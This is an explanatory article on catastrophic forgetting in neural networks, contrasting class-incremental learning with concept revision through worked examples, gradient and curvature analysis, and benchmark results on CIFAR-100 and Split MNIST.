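# Catastrophic forgetting and concept revision in neural networks: class-incremental learning compared with a full curriculum

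## Learning in sequence: adding concepts and changing them

Catastrophic forgetting is an artificial neural network's abrupt loss of performance on what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. A network that learns one set of categories and then trains only on another tends to get the new set right and the old set wrong, often after very little new training. Experiments in 1989 first showed the effect in small networks, and later work found it in modern deep networks too. Continual learning is the field that tries to overcome it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time.

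Most of this research tests whether a network can learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, describe the dominant set-up, in which researchers split an existing dataset into non-overlapping groups of categories and train the network on one group after another. The correct label for a picture never changes in this set-up, but outside the laboratory it can, as when biologists reclassify a species or a company redraws its product categories. The network then has to forget some of the labels it learned, and a method designed to preserve old labels may not help it replace a few of them.

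### What a network learns, and how

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. A typical deep-learning system in 2015 had perhaps hundreds of millions of weights (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015).

Training turns the knobs. It needs labelled examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's scores lie from the desired ones. For every weight, an algorithm computes how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up by a tiny amount. All these slopes together form the gradient. A gradient step then moves each weight a little way against its own slope:

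new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step changes the weight to 0.48. A single step has almost no effect, so training takes many. According to the Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 1.28 million images for 90 passes in batches of 256 takes 450,000 steps.

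In such a system, a concept is a learned rule that assigns a label or meaning to inputs. The network's concept of "vehicle" is whatever makes the vehicle score highest for some pictures and not for others. An ordinary network stores this rule in its weights, most of which it also uses for other concepts, so it has no separate entry for "vehicle" that an engineer could look up and amend. LeCun and colleagues describe how early layers typically respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges, and still later ones to parts of familiar objects. An edge detector that helps identify a car door also helps identify a coat, so a training step that improves the network's answer for cars can change its answer for people.

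### Stability and plasticity

Those shared weights must support both stability, the ability to keep what the network has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) explain in *The stability-plasticity dilemma* that a system with too much plasticity constantly loses what it had encoded, while one with too much stability cannot encode new material efficiently. It is easy to get one by giving up the other, since a network that never updates again is perfectly stable but learns nothing new.

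The conflict also arises outside neural networks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work on learners that keep their estimates in a table, with one cell per situation and action. These learners have to overwrite old estimates to keep up with present conditions, and they do worse at the present task if they preserve them. Neural networks have additional problems, including shared weights and loss of plasticity, in which changes that build up over a long course of training can leave a network progressively worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers the past.

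Ordinary training hides most of this because it shuffles the data. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, the software puts the whole dataset into a new random order at the start of each pass and cuts it into small batches. If half the images show vehicles and half show pedestrians, a batch of 256 holds about 128 of each, and the gradient step follows the average of the gradients from all 256 images. When a change to a weight would help the network recognize vehicles but ruin its recognition of pedestrians, the gradients from the pedestrian images in the same batch oppose that change. Training resolves the conflict over hundreds of thousands of small updates, and the final accuracy does not show that there was one.

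If the same network sees the same images, but all the pedestrians first and then all the vehicles, the loss during the second half includes no pedestrians. An update that ruins the network's ability to recognize pedestrians therefore does not increase the loss. Only the order of the images has changed, so too little capacity in the network cannot be the basic explanation for the forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that a network that forgets the first task when it learns two in sequence can learn both when the training interleaves them.

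Training on everything at once has a benefit besides preventing forgetting, though the two are easily confused. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on two tasks with images of handwritten digits. One task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the other was to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones in noisy images. They then tested whether it could tell odd from even in noisy images, which draws on both tasks. In one version, they saved a copy of the network after each task and pooled the copies' features, so that nothing it had learned could be lost. This version did better than plain sequential training but worse than a network trained on both tasks' data together.

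The digit task is artificial, but Hess and colleagues found the same gap on standard image benchmarks that they had split at random into four similar chunks. They attribute it to useful features that a network can learn only when it sees the data together. If they are right, a network that forgot nothing would still perform somewhat worse than one trained on the data of all stages at once. Researchers usually treat this joint training as the target.

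### One classifier, five events

A camera system that classifies objects on the road might start with two categories, "pedestrian" and "vehicle", where "vehicle" means anything with an engine, and have no bicycles in its training images. Its owners might then change the categories four times. First, they add "bicycle". Later, they need to treat goods traffic differently, so they split "vehicle" into "car" and "truck". They initially label pickups as cars, then decide this was a mistake and reclassify them as trucks. Finally, they decide the split is more trouble than it is worth and merge the two categories back into "vehicle".

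| Event | Correct answer for a hatchback | for a pickup | for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn "vehicle" | vehicle | vehicle | none yet |
| Add "bicycle" | vehicle | vehicle | bicycle |
| Split vehicles | car | car | bicycle |
| Correct the boundary | car | truck | bicycle |
| Return to the old scheme | vehicle | vehicle | bicycle |

Only the addition of "bicycle" is class-incremental learning. An early definition, in *iCaRL* (2016), describes a learner that meets new classes over time and can at any moment choose among all the classes it has met so far. Every answer that was right before "bicycle" was added is still right afterwards, so any change an update makes to the old columns of the table is damage.

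The split reverses this for part of the system's knowledge. After it, a network that still answers "vehicle" for a hatchback is wrong, even though it has forgotten nothing. It must still remember pedestrians and bicycles as well as before. The boundary correction is narrower still, since it should change the answer only for pickups, although they look a lot like the cars and trucks around them.

Such corrections naturally follow a split. In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) distinguish what changed from where it changed. A written notice can specify that "vehicle" now comes in two sorts but leave unclear what a borderline case looks like. A few labelled images can show the border at one spot but reveal little about how the new categories relate to each other. Lamaakal and colleagues conclude that a system needs both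 kinds of information.

The network once had exactly the "vehicle" rule it now has to return to, and how easily it does so depends on what the earlier updates did. If they destroyed the old rule, the network has to learn it again from examples. If they left it recoverable, the return might be easy, but the network could also have kept wrongly answering "vehicle" while the split was in force. Meinert and colleagues warn against equating stability with immutability. They judge a change by whether it harms abilities that still apply *or may be needed again*, and don't count overwriting a weight or a stored record as a failure in itself. By that standard, the old "vehicle" rule was worth keeping after the split, so long as the network stopped answering with it.

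Shuffling worked for pedestrians and vehicles, but it does not work here. If the owners pool the images from every stage, with the labels each image had at the time, and train on them all, similar pickups will be labelled "vehicle", "car" and "truck". Nothing in a picture shows which label is current, so with the usual classification loss the network can do no better than spread its scores in proportion to how often each label occurs. To get the current label, someone has to relabel the old images, drop them, or give the network some sign of which labelling scheme applies.

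Adding a concept and changing one are harder to separate in real datasets than in the table. Many datasets have a catch-all category for objects without a class of their own. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, give the example of Mapillary, a collection of street images. Its first version put traffic islands in the catch-all, and a later version gave them their own class. For a network trained on the first version, the traffic island is both a new category and a changed answer. Lin and colleagues treat class-incremental learning as a special case of refining old categories, in which the catch-all is the category being refined. This works when the network has an output for the catch-all. The camera system had no such output, so bicycles were only a new category for it.

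### "Full curriculum" and "curriculum learning"

"Full curriculum", which is not a standard term, here means an ordered course of learning in which later stages may add, refine, correct, withdraw or restore concepts. The camera system went through a small one. A concept revision is a change in the correct answer for inputs the system has already learned about. A reversion is a revision that restores an earlier version of a concept, such as the return to "vehicle".

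"Full curriculum" is easily confused with "curriculum learning", an older term for showing a network easy examples before hard ones. The older term comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009). In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less in shape, and then on the full range. It did best when it spent half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes. Seeing more images did not explain the gain, because a network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse.

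A square counts as a rectangle in both stages. That is no accident of the experiment, since the formal definition requires it. Bengio and colleagues start from a target distribution P, the data the network should ultimately learn from, where each example z can be a picture together with its label. At step λ of the curriculum, which runs from 0 to 1, the network trains on

Qλ(z) ∝ Wλ(z) P(z)

where the weighting W lies between 0 and 1, may rise but never fall for any example, and reaches 1 for all of them at the end. (The variety of the data, measured by entropy, also has to grow along the way.) The last stage is therefore the target itself. Now take a pair that the final scheme rejects, such as a pickup with the label "car". Its probability under P is zero, and zero times any weighting is zero, so it cannot appear at any stage. A curriculum in the 2009 sense never teaches anything that a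 later stage takes back.

A full curriculum has no fixed target of this kind. The right answers at one stage may be wrong at the next and right again after that, and the lessons need not run from easy to hard. Evidence that easy-to-hard ordering speeds up training or improves final accuracy therefore does not show that a network can give up an outdated concept, and Bengio and colleagues do not suggest that it does.

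### Systems that change after release

None of this would matter much for a network that is trained only once, because its developers could settle the categories first and shuffle all the training data. Much of deep learning still works roughly this way. Meinert and colleagues note that developers commonly train a network in a separate phase and then deploy it with fixed weights. Problems arise when the categories change while the network is still in use.

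Lamaakal and colleagues give a driving example similar to the one above. An early scheme puts all road vehicles in one category, and a later policy separates passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles because the car has to act differently around each. A network that retained its original training perfectly would still label an ambulance simply as a vehicle, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that measures only retention of old labels. Nothing in the images would reveal the change either, because ambulances look the same before and after it.

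Splits of this kind are well documented. Lin and colleagues report that when Mapillary's curators revised their scheme between 2017 and 2021, they refined 10 of its 66 classes, merged some objects into new classes, and ended with 116 classes. *CLEO* (2024), a paper on the same problem, gives the example of the old "billboard" class, which became several classes of signage for advertisements, information and stores. Full reversions are less well documented. The cases in Lin and colleagues mostly go from coarse to fine classes, with some merging, though Lamaakal and colleagues included recurring definitions in their benchmark.

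Practitioners in industry usually handle new data by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch, despite the cost. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that training a finished network only on the new data does not work, and that continuing on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Retraining can use the existing labels unchanged if the update only adds a category, but some of those labels are out of date once a category has been revised. Mapillary's curators therefore relabelled their old images from the beginning. The makers of Argoverse, a driving dataset that refined its "bus" class, labelled new images instead. This avoided relabelling, but a school bus is now a "bus" in the older images and a "school-bus" in the newer ones.

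## Why training on new concepts overwrites old ones

### Addition facts and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network addition in two blocks. The first block held the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Once the network had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two and kept testing it on both blocks. Within five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the 15th trial the network got none right. The outputs were often closer to the code for a wrong number than to the code for the right one, so strict marking does not explain the drop. In the first trials on the twos, the network even got worse at 1+2 and 2+1, which appeared in both blocks with the same answers.

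Their other experiment copied a study of human memory. Barnes and Underwood (1959) had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once they had mastered the second. The network had lost nearly all of the first list by the time it got half of the second one right. When it should have given an old adjective, its output tended to look like the new one.

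The sums add knowledge, since 4+1 is still 5 after a lesson on 4+2. The word lists are closer to a concept revision, because the network has to learn a new response to "dax", but they are not quite one. McCloskey and Cohen gave the network an extra input that marked which list a question came from, so both responses were still correct, and the network could learn both when it trained on the two lists together. Forgetting "regal" was therefore a failure. Without the list marker, forgetting it would have been correct, and the test would have been whether the network kept the unchanged pairs.

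McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the forgetting by varying the learning rate and the number of hidden units (the units between input and output), training longer on the first list, freezing some of the weights and making the target values less extreme. None of these changes helped enough. Ratcliff (1990) found the same collapse in small and large networks that had to recognize items they had studied, and adding hidden units did not prevent it. The networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned one at a time, but they still forgot many of the grouped items.

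### What one training step does to an old answer

The forgetting follows from the update rule. Call the loss on the old material L_old and its gradient g_old, and call the gradient on the new material g_new. A step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_new. Since g_old lists how fast the old loss rises with each weight, the step changes the old loss by about

change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

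The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. A step on the new data also improves the old answers if the dot product is positive, and makes them worse if it is negative.

This formula has an awkward consequence. Once the network has fully learned the old material, the old loss is at a minimum and g_old is zero, so the formula predicts no forgetting whatever the new lesson is. But the addition network had learned its ones perfectly and lost them anyway. The formula fails because it treats the loss as a straight slope. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, and the ground still rises as soon as you walk up either side. The next term in the approximation captures this:

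change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_new · H g_new)

Here H is the Hessian of the old loss, a table of how quickly the loss's slope along each weight changes as each weight moves. It gives the loss's curvature in every direction the weights could move. The higher the curvature in a direction, the more a step that way raises the old loss, while a step in a flat direction barely changes it.

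Even a network with two weights and no hidden units can show overwriting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. The weights are (1, 0), and the old example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. The output is 1, so the old example has zero loss and zero gradient.

Now a new example arrives, the input (1, 1) with target 0. The output is again 1, which is wrong by 1, and the gradient is the error times the input, or (1, 1). One step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives

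(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The new example's output is now 0, as it should be, but the old example's output has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The old example's loss has risen from 0 to 0.125, and the whole increase comes from the curvature term.

The weights (1, −1) would have fitted both examples. The step did not reach them because both inputs of the new example are 1, so both weights received the same correction. Only the old example indicated that w₁ should stay unchanged, and it was not in the training data. If training now alternates between the two examples, each round removes a quarter of the remaining error on the old one, and the weights approach (1, −1).

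Suppose instead that the correct answer for the input (1, 0) changes from 1 to 0. No weights can fit both the old answer and the new one. To learn the new answer, the network has to change w₁, the weight along which the old loss is curved. Curvature measures how much the old answer depends on a weight, not whether that answer is still correct, and weight penalties based on curvature have the same limitation.

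### How much slope and curvature each contribute

In real networks the old gradient is never exactly zero. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small networks that learned to tell two categories apart, such as zeros and ones, and then another two, such as twos and threes. In networks that had learned their tasks well (average accuracies of 97–99%), the old gradient was 2–7% as long as the new one. After 20 steps of new training, curvature accounted for roughly 65–90% of the damage.

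The results differed for a small image network that reached only 78% on its tasks. When each task had its own outputs, the old task's gradient was 94% as long as the new task's, and the slope term accounted for 57% of the damage. When the tasks shared outputs, curvature still accounted for most of it. The dot product of the gradients is therefore a poor guide to what happens to a concept the network has mastered, but it can matter a good deal for one it has half learned. Both situations are likely in a full curriculum, since a correction can arrive before the network has fully learned the original lesson.

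Overall, networks forgot far more when tasks shared outputs. On the digit tasks, Kwapong found that accuracy on old digits fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points when each pair of digits had its own two outputs, and by 35 points when all pairs used the same two. In one run with shared outputs, accuracy on the old pair fell from 99% to about 16%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the network was usually giving the wrong answer rather than guessing.

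These networks are tiny by current standards. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pretraining, the long first phase of training before a model adapts to a particular task. Pretraining usually runs for so many steps that the gradient becomes small, so what the model forgets later depends mainly on the curvature term. According to the paper, the approximation holds only near the starting weights. If later training moves the weights far enough, low curvature at the start does not guarantee that the model will forget less.

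### Which layers change

Training on a new task damages some parts of a deep network more than others, although the derivation treats all weights alike. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, into two tasks of five categories. They trained three standard types of image network on one task and then the other, using a shared body and a separate output layer for each task. They then compared how each part of the network responded to images before and after the second task. The responses changed a great deal in layers near the output but barely changed in layers near the input.

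A layer can change without causing forgetting, so they also tested the effect of freezing and resetting layers. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned that task almost as well, so those layers barely needed to change. When they reset the highest layers of the shared body to their state after the first task, accuracy on the first task rose sharply. Resetting the same number of low layers helped much less. This makes sense if almost any task can use the edge detectors in the early layers.

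Part of the forgetting seems to come from the new output layer, which starts with random weights. Ramasesh and colleagues found less forgetting when they trained only that layer for up to five passes over the data before letting the rest of the network change, and performance on the second task dropped by almost nothing. Making the networks wider did not help. They forgot about equally across a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights, much as Ratcliff's had thirty years earlier.

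### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

Ramasesh and colleagues found that networks sometimes, but not always, forget less when the new task resembles the old one. Networks that first learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when the second task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. But when the first task mixed two animals with two objects, such as deer, dog, ship and truck, and the second was cat against horse, the networks forgot the animals more than the objects.

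To explain this, they analysed a simplified network in which everything below the final layer stays fixed after the first task. That lower part turns each input into a list of features, and only the final weights continue to learn. One step on the new data then changes the network's score for an old input x by

change in score = −η × sum over new examples x′ of (feature overlap of x and x′) × (error signal of x′)

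The feature overlap is a dot product, and the error signal measures how far the loss pushes the score for x′ up or down. In the two-weight network, the overlap of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1, the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the old output falls by 0.5. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been 0 and the old output would not have changed, however large the error. Training on the old example again would also have changed nothing, because the error would have been 0 despite the full overlap.

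Interference requires both shared features and conflicting outputs. It is worst when tasks are moderately similar, because very different tasks share few features and nearly identical tasks require the same outputs. Similarity here depends on how the network represents the tasks. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to represent animals very differently from objects, so animals activate many of the same features but require different outputs. A network trained on deer and ships together has already learned to separate the two groups, so later training on cats mostly preserves its ability to recognize ships.

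Ramasesh and colleagues tested this directly by blending the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. Forgetting also decreased when they added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar things differently.

Researchers in the 1990s had already tried to reduce the overlap between a network's internal patterns. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, describes a technique that pushed apart the patterns for successive items according to how much the items' answers differed. This significantly reduced forgetting. However, separating all the patterns can hurt generalization, because a network generalizes from one item to another through the features they share.

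In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found the same peak by theory in a different kind of model. They generated each task's answers with a small fixed network, the teacher, and trained a second network, the student, to imitate one teacher and then another. This let them set the similarity of the two tasks exactly. The student had enough hidden units to imitate both teachers at once, yet it forgot the most when the teachers' input weights were moderately correlated. They suggest this is because the student can devote separate units to unrelated teachers, while correlated teachers are harder to separate.

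They also distinguished between similarity in the features two tasks use and similarity in their final weights. Telling odd digits from even ones and small digits from large ones can use the same features with different final weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but can use the same final weights. For a given total amount of similarity, forgetting was worst when the two types were about equal. Peak forgetting was mildest when the tasks had unrelated features and matching final weights, but long-term forgetting was mildest when the tasks were identical. A single number for task similarity will therefore not predict forgetting very well.

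In most of these experiments each task had its own output layer, so training never required replacing an old answer with a new one. When a label changes, the same inputs have conflicting old and new labels, so the overlap formula predicts a large change to the old answer. The teacher wants that change, but the answers for similar inputs may change too. If the owners of the road camera relabel pickups as trucks, cars that share features with pickups are most at risk of an unwanted change, while pedestrians should be fairly safe.

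Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on six broad categories, then replaced the animals in two of them. In "medium mammals", for example, they replaced foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Of the four unchanged categories, "large carnivores" lost the most accuracy. The other three were electrical devices, food containers and vehicles.

### Why unrelated tasks interfere as well

Networks forget even when the tasks have nothing obvious in common, so similarity in the data cannot fully explain forgetting. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three pairs of tasks: two sets of photograph categories, digit images followed by randomly rotated versions of the same data, and photographs followed by judging the sentiment of sentences. In each case they compared the new task's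 updates with the directions in which the old task's loss curved most sharply.

Directions in which the old loss curves sharply are rare, so a random step in a space with millions of dimensions would almost always miss them and do negligible harm. But nearly 10% of the actual update, by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, roughly 150 times what chance would give. Peng and colleagues estimate that this alignment makes the update cause about a thousand times as much forgetting as a random step of the same length. An estimate from the slope alone captured little of the damage and sometimes predicted an improvement. The curvature estimate followed the early rise in the old loss much better, though it did not account for all of it.

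They argue that the old weights influence the direction of the new updates. Training with the usual penalty on large weights tends to leave layers that pass on a few patterns strongly and almost suppress the rest. To compute the gradient for one layer, the algorithm sends the input forward through the layers before it and the error backward through the layers after it. Both signals are therefore dominated by the few patterns those layers pass on. The old answers also depend on those patterns, so the old loss is steep in the directions the updates take. A network with a single layer of weights has no other layers to filter the signals, so its forgetting depends mainly on the data, as in the two-weight example.

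The proof behind this explanation covers only the first step of new training in deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear operations that ordinary networks have between layers. It also assumes that the new data are a random rotation of the old. In that setting, alignment behaves much as predicted. It jumps when the network goes from one layer to two, and weakens when the old task needs more independent patterns. Peng and colleagues also observed the alignment in three modern types of image network, but they do not establish how it arises there.

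### Lost knowledge and knowledge out of reach

A network that gives the wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned about the right one. In the two-weight example the old output fell to 0.5, and a couple of steps on the old example would bring most of it back. In 1989 Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring forgetting by savings, an idea that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on human memory a century before. They tested the network on the old material, then retrained it and counted how much training it needed. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly. Later experiments found cases where they did not, so networks sometimes lose more of what they learned. By the 1993 workshop all the contributors were measuring savings, according to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*.

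Ramasesh and colleagues found that deep networks quickly relearned categories they had forgotten. They trained networks on one set of five photograph categories, then on a second set, then on the first set again, for 90 passes each time. Accuracy on the first set collapsed during the second phase and recovered soon after training on that set resumed. One type of network, the ResNet, ended up clearly more accurate than a copy trained on the first set for all 270 passes.

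They also examined the networks with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input while the network stays fixed. If a probe can sort the old categories, the network still contains the information needed to tell them apart, even when its output layer no longer uses it. As a control, they trained probes on networks with random, untrained weights.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
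|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| After the second task | 48% | 59% | 59% |
| Probe on the network after the second task | 80% | 76% | 79% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 45% | 42% | 54% |

The probes recovered between 83% and 96% of the lost accuracy, depending on the network type. They also relied more on early layers than probes did before the forgetting, which agrees with the finding that late layers change most. Much of the forgetting in these networks therefore looks like a broken connection between surviving features and the right answer. Researchers have since described a similar effect in language models as "spurious forgetting".

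The probe results do not prove that the old concepts survived. A probe trains on labelled images from the first task, so it learns the old categories afresh from whatever features the network provides. The untrained networks show that a large set of random features would not be enough, but training on the second task alone might have produced features nearly as good for the first, since both tasks consist of everyday photographs. Probing a network trained only on the second task would have been a stricter control.

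Fast relearning has the same ambiguity, which matters when a network returns to an old concept. When the camera system goes from "car" and "truck" back to "vehicle", it might learn quickly because some of the old rule is still in the weights, or because a network that recognizes cars and trucks already has every feature it needs. Telling these apart would require a second network that learned "car" and "truck" from the start and never had a "vehicle" category. If the second network learns the merged category just as fast, the first network's earlier experience with "vehicle" gave it no advantage.

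## What class-incremental benchmarks test and what they assume

### One benchmark from start to finish

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories, with 500 training images and 100 test images in each. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, used it for a typical class-incremental test. They divided the categories at random into ten stages of ten. In the first stage, they trained the network on the 5,000 images of its ten categories, using each image about 256 times. Those images then became unavailable, and the network trained on the next ten categories. After the tenth stage, the network had to assign each of the 10,000 test images to one of the 100 categories. They repeated the procedure ten times, with a new random division each time.

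During training, the learning method is given the boundaries between stages. At test time, the network gets only the picture, so if the picture shows a category from stage 3, nothing narrows the answer to that stage's ten categories.

*Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the task as one in which the learner trains only on the current stage's data and is tested after every stage on all the categories so far. Many benchmarks relax the training rule and let the learner keep a small memory of old images. Some allow a fixed number of images per category, so the memory grows with every stage. Others fix the total, so each category's share shrinks. With ten new categories per stage, a total of 2,000 images allows 200 per category after the first stage and 20 after the tenth.

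The results can be compared with two reference scores. The lower is the accuracy after ordinary training on one stage after another, with no protection against forgetting, and the upper is the accuracy after joint training. In the test by van de Ven and colleagues, these were 7.7% and 49.8%. Even after joint training, the network misclassified about half the images because it was small and the images are hard to classify.

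### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same sequence of stages in three versions, which differ in what the network must infer at test time. The difference is clearest in Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five stages of two, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

In task-incremental learning, the network is told which stage each image comes from. For a 2 from the second stage, it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told the stage, but it does not need to be, because the possible answers are the same in every stage, such as "even" and "odd". A more natural example is recognizing the same objects indoors and then outdoors. In class-incremental learning, the network is not told the stage and has to choose among all ten digits.

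If x is the image, c the stage and y the label within that stage, the network has to learn these mappings:

task-incremental: (x, c) → y

domain-incremental: x → y

class-incremental: x → (c, y)

A class-incremental learner therefore has to infer the stage, at least implicitly. This makes an enormous difference to the scores on CIFAR-100.

| Final accuracy on CIFAR-100, ten stages | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
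|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stage by stage | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per category | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

EWC penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier stages. LwF penalizes deviations from the earlier network's outputs on the current images. Replay mixes stored images from earlier stages into the current training. All three perform almost as well as joint training when the network is given the stage each image comes from. Without that information, EWC performs barely better than training with no protection against forgetting.

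The task-incremental scores are less impressive than they look. Van de Ven and colleagues found that training a separate small network for each stage, which makes forgetting impossible, scored 76.8%, slightly more than EWC or replay. They consider this a fairer lower reference point than ordinary training. A method can beat it only if learning one stage helps with another.

None of the three versions was designed for concept revision. The task-incremental mapping can give a picture both its old label and its new one if c stands for the labelling scheme in force, much as the list marker did in McCloskey and Cohen's word lists. But to pass that test, a network must keep giving the old label whenever c indicates the old scheme, while the owners of the road camera want the network to stop using that label.

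### Average accuracy and forgetting

Let a(k, t) be the accuracy on the categories of stage k after the network has trained on stage t. The average accuracy after stage t is

A(t) = [a(1, t) + a(2, t) + … + a(t, t)] / t

Forgetting compares the present accuracy on an old stage with the best earlier one:

f(k, t) = highest of a(k, k), …, a(k, t−1), minus a(k, t)

F(t) is the mean of these drops over all stages before t. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure of forgetting and one of "intransigence", a network's inability to update its knowledge.

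Here is an invented example with three stages.

| | Stage 1 categories | Stage 2 categories | Stage 3 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90% | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 60% | 88% | – |
| After stage 3 | 30% | 50% | 85% |

The final average accuracy is (30 + 50 + 85) / 3 = 55%. Accuracy has dropped by 90 − 30 = 60 points on the first stage and by 88 − 50 = 38 points on the second, so forgetting, the average of these drops, is 49 points. Some papers instead report the mean of the average accuracies after each stage. For the same network, this gives a much higher figure of (90 + 74 + 55) / 3 = 73%.

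Average accuracy alone does not show whether a network has forgotten an old task or failed to learn a new one. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues compare a network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second with one that scores the reverse. Both average 50%. Their forgetting scores differ, but the second network's is perfect even though it learned nothing new.

Forgetting scores in class-incremental tests can overstate how much a network has forgotten. The network chooses among ten categories after stage 1 and among a hundred after stage 10, so its accuracy on the first ten would fall even if it had lost nothing. In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed measuring what the network still knows about the first k stages by testing it on images from those stages and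 ignoring its scores for all later categories. They then compare the result with the best the network has achieved on the same categories.

In the invented example, suppose the final network gets 84% of the first-stage images right when it can choose only from first-stage categories. By this measure, forgetting accounts for 6 points of the original drop. The other 54 points come from assigning first-stage images to later categories.

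### Categories that never meet in training

*Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) explains this kind of mistake by breaking a classifier down into pairs of categories. A classifier for cats, dogs, rabbits and ducks has six pairs to tell apart. If cats and dogs come in the first stage and rabbits and ducks in the second, training covers cat against dog and rabbit against duck, but not the other four pairs. With 100 categories split evenly into ten stages, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs fall within a stage. The categories in the other 4,500 pairs, or 91%, never appear together in training. Khademi Nori and Kim call the resulting errors task confusion. They object to calling them forgetting because the network never learned to tell, for example, cats from rabbits.

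That claim is slightly too strong for the usual set-up, in which the network has one output per category and the loss compares all of them. A training step on a picture of a rabbit raises the rabbit score and lowers the others, including the cat score, so the network learns to prefer "rabbit" to "cat" when it sees a rabbit. But with no cats in the data, it gets no training in preferring "cat" when it sees a cat, and it can lower the cat score for every picture without increasing the loss.

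The result is a strong bias towards recent categories. In a comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, ordinary training on Split MNIST ended at 19.9% accuracy. A network would score about 20% if it classified the last two digits perfectly and never output any other digit.

Storing old images reduces the bias but does not remove it, because new images usually far outnumber the stored ones. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues note that the output layer's weights tend to be larger for newer categories. Several methods rescale the scores to compensate, but a large gap to joint training remains.

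The probability of a category splits into two factors, one for each part of the problem:

P(class given x) = P(class given x and stage) × P(stage given x)

Suppose a network is shown a picture of a cat. Among the first-stage classes, it assigns "cat" a probability of 0.95, so it can tell cats from dogs. But it assigns the first stage as a whole a probability of only 0.3, so the overall probability of "cat" is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The second stage has the remaining 0.7. If the network assigns "rabbit" a probability of 0.8 among the second-stage classes, the overall probability of "rabbit" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the network answers "rabbit".

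Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used this decomposition in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* to work out what a class-incremental learner needs. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which turns the product into a sum. For the cat, the total loss is 1.26, of which 0.05 comes from choosing within the stage and 1.20 from choosing the stage (figures are rounded). Neither part can be negative, so the total is small exactly when both parts are small. Kim and colleagues also show that choosing the stage is closely tied to the known problem of recognizing when an image belongs to none of the categories a classifier has learned.

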